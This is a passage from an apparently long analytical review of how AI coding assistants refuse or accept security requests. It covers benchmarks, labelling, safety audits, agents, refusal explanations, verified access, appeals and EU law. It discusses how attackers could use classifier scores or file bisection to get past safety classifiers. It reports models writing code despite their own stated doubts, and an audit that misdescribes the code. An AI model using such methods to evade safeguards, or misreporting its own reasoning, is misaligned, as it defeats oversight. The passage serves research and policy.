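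When JAWS-Bench supplied partly written malicious projects, attacks succeeded in 71% to 75% of cases. This fits RMCBench's contrast, although a successful attack isn't the same measure as an acceptance. RedCode tested 19 models as agents and found the opposite, with models rejecting risky instructions less often in ordinary language than in code. OpenAI's refusal rate for Astra is much more recent but is based on a different set of prompts.

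None of the thirteen collections reports how well independent annotators agreed on which responses count as refusals. Some use their authors' own labels, and others use a language model or an automatic check, such as running the code. MalwareBench did compare its automatic judge, GPT-4o, with three experts on 300 responses, and the judge agreed with the experts on about 80% of them.

Scam2Prompt shows why harmful code doesn't always mean the model should have refused. Its prompts are ordinary development tasks with no stated malicious purpose, but the models sometimes answered with code containing scam URLs. Refusing such a task would normally be an over-refusal. An auditor would need to explain why the model wrote the scam URLs, and explaining why it accepted the task wouldn't help.

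### A bank of labelled prompts

In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) tried to make one part of the measurement more consistent. Many collections mix requests for harmful programs with requests for harmful information, which models may treat differently. Their review mentions an unpublished test in which 13 coding models refused nearly all the requests for information but fewer of the matched requests for programs, with gaps of 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points.

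They combined 6,675 prompts from eight collections and asked five language models to label each one "code" or "knowledge". A label needed at least three votes. The result was 4,748 code prompts, 1,923 knowledge prompts and four undecided ones, and all five judges agreed on 76.9% of the prompts. Young and Moody measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree:

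kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two judges picked at random gave a prompt the same label 90.4% of the time. Chance alone would have produced about 58.8%, so kappa is (0.904 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588) ≈ 0.77. An earlier panel of five different models had labelled 3,133 of the same prompts, and the two panels' verdicts matched on 94.45% of them.

The labels are therefore fairly consistent, although Young and Moody didn't check them against human judgments. They indicate only whether a prompt asks for a program, not whether a model should refuse it. Young and Moody describe all 4,748 code prompts as malicious-code requests, but the judges didn't assess whether the prompts were malicious. Of these prompts, 971 come from Scam2Prompt, and a model that accepted all 971 would look unsafe in a simple count of refusals, even if it wrote only the harmless code a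 developer would expect.

The project also had trouble telling a model's refusals from blocks by the service hosting it. One judge, an open OpenAI model, returned no label for 123 prompts. Young and Moody concluded that a filter at the hosting service had rejected these prompts, because harmless ones went through. Anyone measuring acceptance through such a service could mistake the filter's decisions for the model's.

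The thirteen collections contain few requests involving firmware, hardware, connected devices or attacks through software suppliers, and ten of them consist only of single requests and replies. They record what a model did but not whether it detected the risk. ASTRA, a collection of 1,995 prompts, could help with this because it includes a written explanation of what makes each request harmful. Researchers could compare that explanation with whatever the model wrote before accepting.

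### What impossible requests show

A model's acceptance of a request need not reflect a judgment. The best evidence for this comes from requests that nobody can fulfil. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 such requests. Some asked for a mathematically impossible algorithm, and others named a software package that doesn't exist. The researchers also wrote 91 similar requests that could be fulfilled, and sent both sets to 17 open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters.

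The models answered 54% of the impossible requests with invented code. They declined 31%, which Dasu and colleagues count as correct refusals, although the models declined because the requests were impossible, not for safety or policy reasons. They answered the other 15% soundly without declining, for example by correcting a misspelled package name and using the right package. The models wrongly declined only one of 1,547 attempts at the possible requests, so those that spotted impossible requests weren't just declining everything.

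About two-thirds of the invented answers came with no warning, and the answer doesn't show whether the model missed the problem or never checked for one. In another 19%, the model wrote that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, but supplied the code anyway. In these cases, the model had reached a suitable judgment but didn't act on it. The split is approximate because the language model that sorted the invented answers agreed with a human on only 67% of the answers they compared.

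Dasu and colleagues conclude that models decline requests that look suspicious and comply with those that look ordinary. The models invented code for 14% of requests with a misspelled package name, but for 94% of requests that named a believable but nonexistent JavaScript package. Wording also seemed to matter. The models invented code for 64% of requests presented as internal documentation and 43% of requests from someone learning the language, but the tasks also differed, because each appeared with only one wording.

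We can't use the 54% to estimate how often models accept malicious requests without considering the risk, because companies train models specifically to recognise harm, and a model could be good at that but still bad at noticing invented packages. Dasu and colleagues also tested no closed models and took only one answer per request. Their results do show that a model can write complete, confident code without having successfully checked the request, or after expressing a doubt that should have stopped it. Tian and colleagues' altered models similarly complied with requests that their activations still distinguished as harmful.

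### A safety audit written before the code

If the code doesn't show whether the model considered the risk, the model could write down its assessment first, as PurpCode does. Tan, Wang and Tan (2026) tested a way of doing this without further training in *Structured Safety Auditing for Balancing Code Correctness and Content Safety*. Their prompt makes the model identify anything harmful in the request, state how it will deal with it, and list what the program must do before writing the code.

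The harm in their experiment was an offensive word. They took two sets of ordinary Python exercises and added an instruction to rename part of the program with one of five such words. This produced 820 requests from one set and 2,135 from the other. The ideal response was correct code without the word, and a warning. The table shows how often five models gave this response on the larger set.

| Model | Request only | With a short safety reminder | With the audit, no worked example | With the audit and a worked example |
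|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9% | 22% | 55% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-coder 7B | 1% | 9% | 15% | 59% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-coder 6.7B | 7% | 5% | 8% | 33% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 2% | 1% | 8% | 21% |

Asking the models to think step by step made little difference. For all five models, the full audit also raised the share of programs that passed their tests, so on this set safety improved without making the code less likely to work. On the smaller set, the rate of ideal responses with the full audit ranged from 3% to 64%. CodeGemma had the lowest rate because it mostly wrote text and no code.

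These are large improvements, but the prompt gave the models a lot of help. The worked example showed a harmful renaming instruction and how to deal with it, which is what the test required. Even without the example, the prompt listed offensive names among the things to look for. Tan and colleagues didn't test malicious programs, whose harm lies in what the code does and is harder to spot than an offensive word. Every request they tested contained something offensive, so the results don't show how often the audit would raise false alarms.

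For an auditor, it matters more whether the written assessment is faithful, and one of Tan and colleagues' examples gives reason for doubt. Without the worked example, DeepSeek-coder wrote that a task contained nothing inappropriate, although the instruction included the word "genocide". Its code nevertheless left the word out. Someone reading only the assessment would conclude that the model had missed the problem and expect the word to appear in the program.

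Researchers could test this by editing the audit, as in the experiment proposed for refusals. If the offensive word appeared much more often after they changed the audit to state that nothing needed attention, the audit would be affecting the code.

### Records and tests of accepted requests

A provider could also record which checks an accepted request passed and how close each came to stopping it. An invented record for the password script might look like this:

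| Check | Result | Point at which the system blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifier, request and files | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Cyber classifier, finished script | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Account status | Standard | Not applicable |
| Same request sent again 20 times | Model refused 3 times | Not applicable |

An auditor could see from this record that both classifier checks nearly blocked the script and that the model sometimes refused the request. A slightly stricter threshold might have prevented the acceptance. If the scores had been 0.02 and the model had never refused, the request might have been harmless, or the whole system might have failed to detect this kind of harm. The auditor couldn't tell which from the record alone, so someone would still have to examine the script.

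Recording scores should take little extra computation, because the classifiers already calculate them. Resending requests takes more, so a provider would probably do it only during an investigation. It would need to have kept the conversation, the files and the versions of the models involved, but providers promise some customers not to retain their data.

Counterfactual tests also work on acceptances, but the tester has to look for changes that produce a refusal. If an assistant accepts a request every time, deleting an alarming word can't make it accept more often. She has to remove something reassuring or add a reason to refuse. With the provider's permission, she might try both on the password script, with these expected results:

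| Change | Assistant relied on the migration plan | Assistant missed the risk | Assistant never considered the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the migration plan | More refusals | No change | No change |
| State that the staff haven't agreed | More refusals | More refusals | No change |

Real results would be harder to interpret. An assistant that considered the risk but judged such scripts always acceptable would produce the same pattern as one that never considered it. The wording of the added sentence might also cause refusals, so she should try the sentence in a plainly harmless request too.

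### Agent tasks without a single decision point

These methods assume that the assistant receives a request and either accepts or refuses it. But an agent may take dozens of steps over several hours, and it can accept a task long before anything harmful happens. Suppose a company asks an agent to prepare an old file server for disposal. The agent lists the user accounts, copies a folder of passwords to another machine, turns off logging and deletes old records. Each step has an ordinary explanation, but together they look like a theft and a cover-up.

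RedCode and JAWS-Bench therefore evaluate the whole sequence of actions. RedCode runs the agent in an isolated environment and checks what it did. JAWS-Bench checks separately whether the agent complied, whether the attack would succeed, whether the code is valid and whether it runs. In its tests, agents that started with an empty project accepted 61% of the malicious requests, but only 27% of the requests led to code that ran from start to finish. Explaining why an agent agreed to a task may therefore not explain how it came to produce something harmful.

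Most collections can't show how a decision develops over a longer exchange. MOCHA is the only one of the thirteen with multi-turn conversations, and one model's refusal rate in those conversations was 54 percentage points lower than for single requests. Young and Moody found no collection that combines long conversations, agents and tools that run code.

An audit before each step wouldn't necessarily help, because each audit could be correct without revealing the steps' combined effect. The agent would also need to review the whole task from time to time, including what it had already copied or deleted.

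Researchers could find out where the outcome was settled by adapting the method that Yamaguchi and colleagues used on chains of thought. They would restart the agent many times from each point in the task and count how often it went on to do something harmful. Suppose it did so in 2 of 20 runs from the beginning, 3 of 20 after it had listed the accounts and 15 of 20 after it had copied the passwords. The copying would be the step to investigate. If the count instead rose steadily from 2 to 6, 11 and 16, no single step would explain the decision, and a faithful explanation would have to describe the sequence.

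For a task with 50 steps, the test would need 1,000 runs, each in an isolated copy of the system as it stood at the step where that run starts. Researchers could use fewer runs by restarting from every tenth step first, then testing the steps in between wherever the count jumps.

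## How much of the reason to tell the person refused

A provider that knows exactly why its system denied a request still has to decide how much to tell the user. If the developer with the stalled security scan learns that an old test file triggered the classifier, he can remove it and carry on, but the same message would show an attacker what to disguise. So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly told users what kind of harm they were concerned about, but not what in the request raised the concern.

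### What users see now

When a classifier blocks a request sent through Claude's API, the response includes one of five categories and a one-sentence explanation. Anthropic's example is "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." The explanation's wording can change, so Anthropic advises developers to display it but not to write software that depends on the exact wording.

| Category | Concern | Charged if the block comes before any output |
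|---|---|---|
| cyber | Malware or exploit development | No |
| bio | Dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Development of competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Copying the model's internal reasoning into the answer | Yes |
| general_harms | Other areas of the usage policy | No |

To disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, but only in categories where it measures few false positives. "Cyber" is not one of those categories, which suggests that false positives are more common there. When a block fits none of the five categories, the category and explanation stay null, so the developer learns only that a classifier stopped the request.

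The sample sentence meets few of the requirements for a good explanation. The category may identify which classifier flagged the request, but the sentence leaves out what triggered it, the threshold and how close the request was to that threshold. It also has no recourse validity, because it includes nothing that the developer could change. The same sentence would fit both a request for ransomware, which Anthropic means to block, and a request for help reading a log, which Anthropic doesn't mean to block.

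When the system passes a blocked request to a fallback model, the response records what happened better than why. It identifies the model that stopped, the model that took over and the category. But when later requests skip the original model, the responses have no such marker. A developer wondering why an answer was so weak would have to notice that the list of attempts has no entry for the model they requested.

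OpenAI's messages have changed several times. An API error from August 2025, which a developer posted in *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, contained only the phrase "flagged as potentially violating our usage policy" and a suggestion to try a different prompt. By June 2026, Codex users might see a notice that a request required "additional safety checks", followed by either the answer or the words "This content can't be shown". OpenAI said at the time that the content of a request or response could trigger the checks, as could many risky-looking requests from the same account. In the second case, the checks might run on all of the account's requests, even those unrelated to security.

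A user who knew this could at least stop looking for the cause in a harmless request. But the end-of-July version of OpenAI's article *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* no longer explained what triggers the checks. OpenAI may have changed how the checks worked or only how it described them. The account can still matter, as it does with Astra's stricter refusal boundary.

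In the July version, OpenAI still advised users to narrow the request, focus on a defensive outcome and omit unnecessary exploit details. This is more useful than Anthropic's sample sentence, but everyone gets the same advice. The developer with the stalled scan had already asked for something defensive, and the advice wouldn't lead him to the test file. OpenAI also warned that rewording a request doesn't change whether it is allowed. That is true of the policy, but rewording can change whether a classifier blocks the request.

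The API now returns the error code "cyber_policy", which identifies the subject as Anthropic's category does. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* (current in November 2026), the code can mean that the organization has temporarily lost access to the model. For customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain, it can also mean that a single request looked suspicious. A developer would respond very differently to these two problems. An organization that doesn't send a separate identifier for each user can lose access as a whole, so the cause may even be someone else's activity.

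Some error messages give more detail. In *Azure OpenAI API HTTP 400 content filter error*, a user of Microsoft's cloud service describes a blocked question about an industrial safety instrument. The error showed the result for each category of harm and rated the one that had caused the block as "medium" severity, but it didn't identify the words responsible.

### Why developers want more detail

Developers can't correct something they can't identify, and several have complained about this on OpenAI's forum. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer describes asking Codex for a tool to export account records from their own software. Codex wrote the tool, and about a day later OpenAI sent a warning for "Cyber Abuse". The developer appealed and says the response didn't identify the prompt, the section of the policy, or what to avoid in future. OpenAI replied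 on the forum that clearer information would be useful, but that it had no timeline for providing it.

horiyuko157, in *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, complained of a warning after ordinary work on web pages. A reply signed "Mark G." suggested that an HTML editor the user had built might have resembled misuse. It added that only a manual review could confirm the cause, and that detailed information might not always be available. In *Security researcher warned for cyber abuse*, a penetration tester reports that OpenAI lifted one warning on appeal but upheld a second, and that he wasn't sure what had triggered it. The author of *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, who recruits security staff, lost an account and blames the candidates' CVs that they had pasted into ChatGPT.

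Nobody outside OpenAI can verify these posts, and people who deserved their warnings may complain too, so they don't show how often the company makes mistakes. The posts also concern user accounts rather than denied requests, and in the first case Codex had accepted the request. They are better evidence of what users want to know, which is fairly modest. The first developer asked for the conversation that had caused the warning, the relevant section of the policy and a brief description of the behaviour, but not for the classifier's threshold or a list of its triggers.

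Too little detail can also make honest developers behave like attackers. A developer who doesn't know what caused a block will probably reword the request and resend it, perhaps many times. OpenAI lists attempts to bypass its safeguards among the reasons for a warning, and a series of reworded security requests could look like such an attempt. In June, OpenAI also said that new, potentially risky activity could extend the period of extra checks on an account.

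### What an attacker could learn

Providers have good reason to withhold some detail, because a precise account of the boundary between accepted and refused requests helps people who want to get around it. But some details help attackers much more than others.

Suppose one of 64 files triggers a block. An attacker who gets no explanation can still find it by sending half the files, then half of whichever group contains the trigger, and so on. This takes six requests if the verdicts are consistent. An honest developer could do the same, but the attacker can automate the work and spread it over several accounts. Withholding the file's name is therefore a fairly weak defence, and it makes honest users do at least as much work.

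An exact score would help the attacker much more. Suppose his request scores 0.90 and the system blocks everything above 0.20. Rewriting one phrase lowers the score to 0.60, and rewriting another leaves it unchanged. The system blocks both versions, so he couldn't tell from the verdicts alone which change had worked. If he can see the scores, he keeps the first change, drops the second and continues until he gets below 0.20. The full message suggested earlier for an invented classifier would give him these numbers, so it would be better to show it to an auditor than to every user.

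| Detail | Use to an honest developer | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model or a classifier decided | Choose between proving authorization and removing content | Choose which safeguard to work on |
| Category in the published policy | Decide whether to appeal, apply for access or give up | Little, since he knows what he asked for |
| File or passage | Remove it | Disguise it |
| Score and threshold | See how close the case was | Measure progress after each change |

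A refusal can reveal something about the code as well as the policy. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how guardrails meant to stop models from helping attackers can signal issues that defenders can interpret and act on. An attacker with someone else's code could presumably use the same signal, and it would be easier to interpret if the refusal named the function that triggered it.

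These are reasons to leave things out, not to give a false or misleading reason. A provider could write, "We can't tell you which part of the conversation caused this." The developer would then know the explanation was incomplete, which he couldn't tell from a sentence that only mentions cyber harm.

### Asking the model for its reasoning

A developer who gets a vague refusal might ask Claude to print everything it thought before refusing, but that request could itself be blocked. The "reasoning_extraction" category covers requests that the model reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer. According to Anthropic, common causes include asking for a scratchpad section, a running log of the model's reasoning or a "reasoning" field in structured output. Such wording may be in a system prompt or a tool description, so the person using the software may never have seen it.

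Users can still ask Claude for a short explanation of its answer, the evidence behind a result or a summary of what it did. Developers can also turn on summaries of its reasoning through the API. Outsiders who see only summaries have less evidence about whether the written reasons are faithful. A summary might omit the sentence that settled the outcome, and nobody could tell without comparing it with the original reasoning.

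Anthropic's guidance on this category is nevertheless much better than its guidance on cyber blocks. It identifies typical triggers and suggests what to ask for instead, and developers whose reworded request also fails can contact support with the request ID. The company evidently considers that much detail safe to share for at least one category.

### Publishing categories and examples

Anthropic publishes its four categories of cyber use to everybody, so an attacker learns nothing extra from being blocked. But the API reports all four as "cyber", so a developer can't tell whether the classifier treated a request as prohibited, high-risk dual use, or low-risk work that fell within the safety margin.

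Adding this label to the notice would help him decide what to do. If the label was "high-risk dual use", he could apply for verified access. If it was "prohibited", applying would probably be a waste of time, and if it was "low-risk dual use", he might try a narrower request or an appeal. The label would sometimes be wrong, since the guard models that Wu and colleagues tested were worse at naming the type of harm than at detecting it. Anthropic would need to measure how often the label was wrong before relying on it.

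### Verified access and what it costs

Verified-access programmes reduce the number of denials instead of explaining them. Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program, and OpenAI's is now called Daybreak, with tiers called Blue and Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports results from an internal test of advanced security requests, such as building chains of exploits and bypassing authentication:

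| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The lower tier therefore made almost no difference to this kind of work. It may help more with ordinary defensive tasks, which this test wasn't designed to measure. Some of the difference between the tiers comes from the model, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less.

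Applicants for this access have to spend money and time and give up privacy. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, verify their identity and sign in with an approved hardware security key. Someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may permanently lose the account. Daybreak isn't available to people under 18 or in some regions.

Anthropic asks applicants for their details and a description of the security work, and aims to respond within seven business days. By default, members must let Anthropic retain their data and let people review conversations that its systems flag, which could be a serious problem for someone handling a client's secrets. Individuals can apply only for the Defense Access tier, whose members must also stop using API keys by 15 December 2026.

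An independent penetration tester may have no way to qualify, even with a signed contract authorizing the work. Membership covers security work on the applicant's own systems. Anthropic requires separate approval for work on a customer's systems, and only an organization already in the programme can apply for it.

A failed application can be as hard to understand as a block. OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification result or give details of the checks behind it. In August 2026, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals, but by November it was offering some applicants another attempt. It also removed some Daybreak Blue users' access because of an error in its verification process, and they had to reapply with no guarantee of success. Anthropic does publish the kinds of reasons that can count against an organization, such as mainly serving military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

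Providers could also use verification to improve explanations. They know who the verified users are and can withdraw their access, so telling those users which file caused a block would be less risky than telling everybody.

### Appeals

A reviewer handling an appeal can correct a mistake without telling the user what triggered the refusal. To help the reviewer find the request, OpenAI asks users to send the exact safety message, the model, the time, a short description of the task and the request ID (a code that identifies one call to the system). If the provider has kept the conversation, the reviewer can look up the cause even if the user doesn't know it.

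The user still has to argue against the refusal without knowing the reason for it. The developer with the stalled scan might write about his right to test the project and never mention the file of attack strings. The reviewer could ask about the file, but the forum complaints describe final decisions made without such questions. If the provider hasn't kept the data, the request ID may not retrieve the conversation, and the developer would have to supply it himself.

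An appeal can also come too late. OpenAI refers to a seven-day limit on API access, and a security team responding to a break-in can't wait that long. Some restrictions can't be reversed. OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that the company cannot currently unblock an individual end user whose identifier it has blocked, although it applies this system to biological and chemical risks.

### Telling auditors more than users

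OpenAI already gives some information to the companies that build products on its models and lets them decide what to tell their own users. OpenAI's *Safety*, a technical reference, describes records of warnings and deactivations with a field for the reason, which can be empty. It also describes alerts about an agent's own actions, which include a "customer-safe" reason and, for some customers who don't allow data retention, a longer generated explanation. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the reason in an alert describes a category and is not a full investigation report. The longer explanation isn't necessarily more faithful than the short reason.

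To check a classifier's blocks, auditors would also need the score, the threshold, the classifier's version and the results of rescoring the conversation without the suspected trigger. They could then test whether the short notices sent to users were true. If an auditor checked 200 notices and found that 190 gave the right category, the provider could publish that result without revealing any triggers. This would give users some reason to trust the notices, but it wouldn't help the developer finish his scan.

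### What European law may require

EU law could entitle some users to a fuller explanation. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give a clear and specific statement of reasons when they restrict a user's content, or suspend a service or account, because the content is illegal or breaks their terms. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools, the rule applied and how to challenge the decision. The developer with the export tool asked for roughly the same information.

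It is uncertain whether the Article applies to a blocked coding request. An assistant that stores conversations and files may count as a hosting service, but its main function is to generate text. A suspended or closed account fits the wording better than a single block, which doesn't remove anything the user has stored. OpenAI says that a safety notice doesn't by itself mean the user broke its policies. This could weaken the user's claim, because the company could argue that it hadn't applied its terms. That would be harder to argue if OpenAI had closed the user's account for violating them.

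The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects individuals, not companies. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 15, people subject to such decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. One blocked request would rarely have such effects, especially if a weaker model then did the work. Losing an account that a freelancer depends on might, but Article 22 would not apply if a person had made the decision. OpenAI says it uses human review before limiting an individual end user's access to the API. Article 15 also gives people a general right to see their personal data, which might include safety flags on their accounts.

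In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a credit-scoring case under the GDPR, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a person was entitled to an explanation of how the system had actually used her data. The court said that a complex formula would not be enough, but that showing how different data would have changed the result might be. A counterfactual explanation like this could tell a suspended developer, for example, how the decision would have differed without a particular group of requests. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

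### Measuring how much detail is safe

A provider could measure how attackers would use more detailed notices. It would recruit developers whose legitimate tasks its classifier blocks, and security testers who have permission to try to obtain harmful code. It would then randomly assign each participant one of three notices and record how many got their requests through with each notice. OpenAI reports that it already uses automated attackers to test Astra, so it could give those programs the different notices too.

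Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 blocked requests are harmless and 100 are harmful, and that the experiment produces these invented results:

| Notice | Harmless requests that eventually get through | Harmful requests that eventually get through |
|---|---|---|
| Category only | 270 of 900 (30%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Category and file | 540 of 900 (60%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| Category, file and score | 585 of 900 (65%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

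Naming the file lets through 270 more harmless requests and 2 more harmful ones, or 135 harmless requests for each harmful one. Adding the score lets through another 45 harmless requests and 18 harmful ones, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. A provider that considers accepting one harmful request as bad as blocking 50 harmless ones should name the file but withhold the score.

The experiment would have to run for several weeks and let the testers share what they learned. A single notice may reveal very little, but real attackers can collect thousands and look for patterns.
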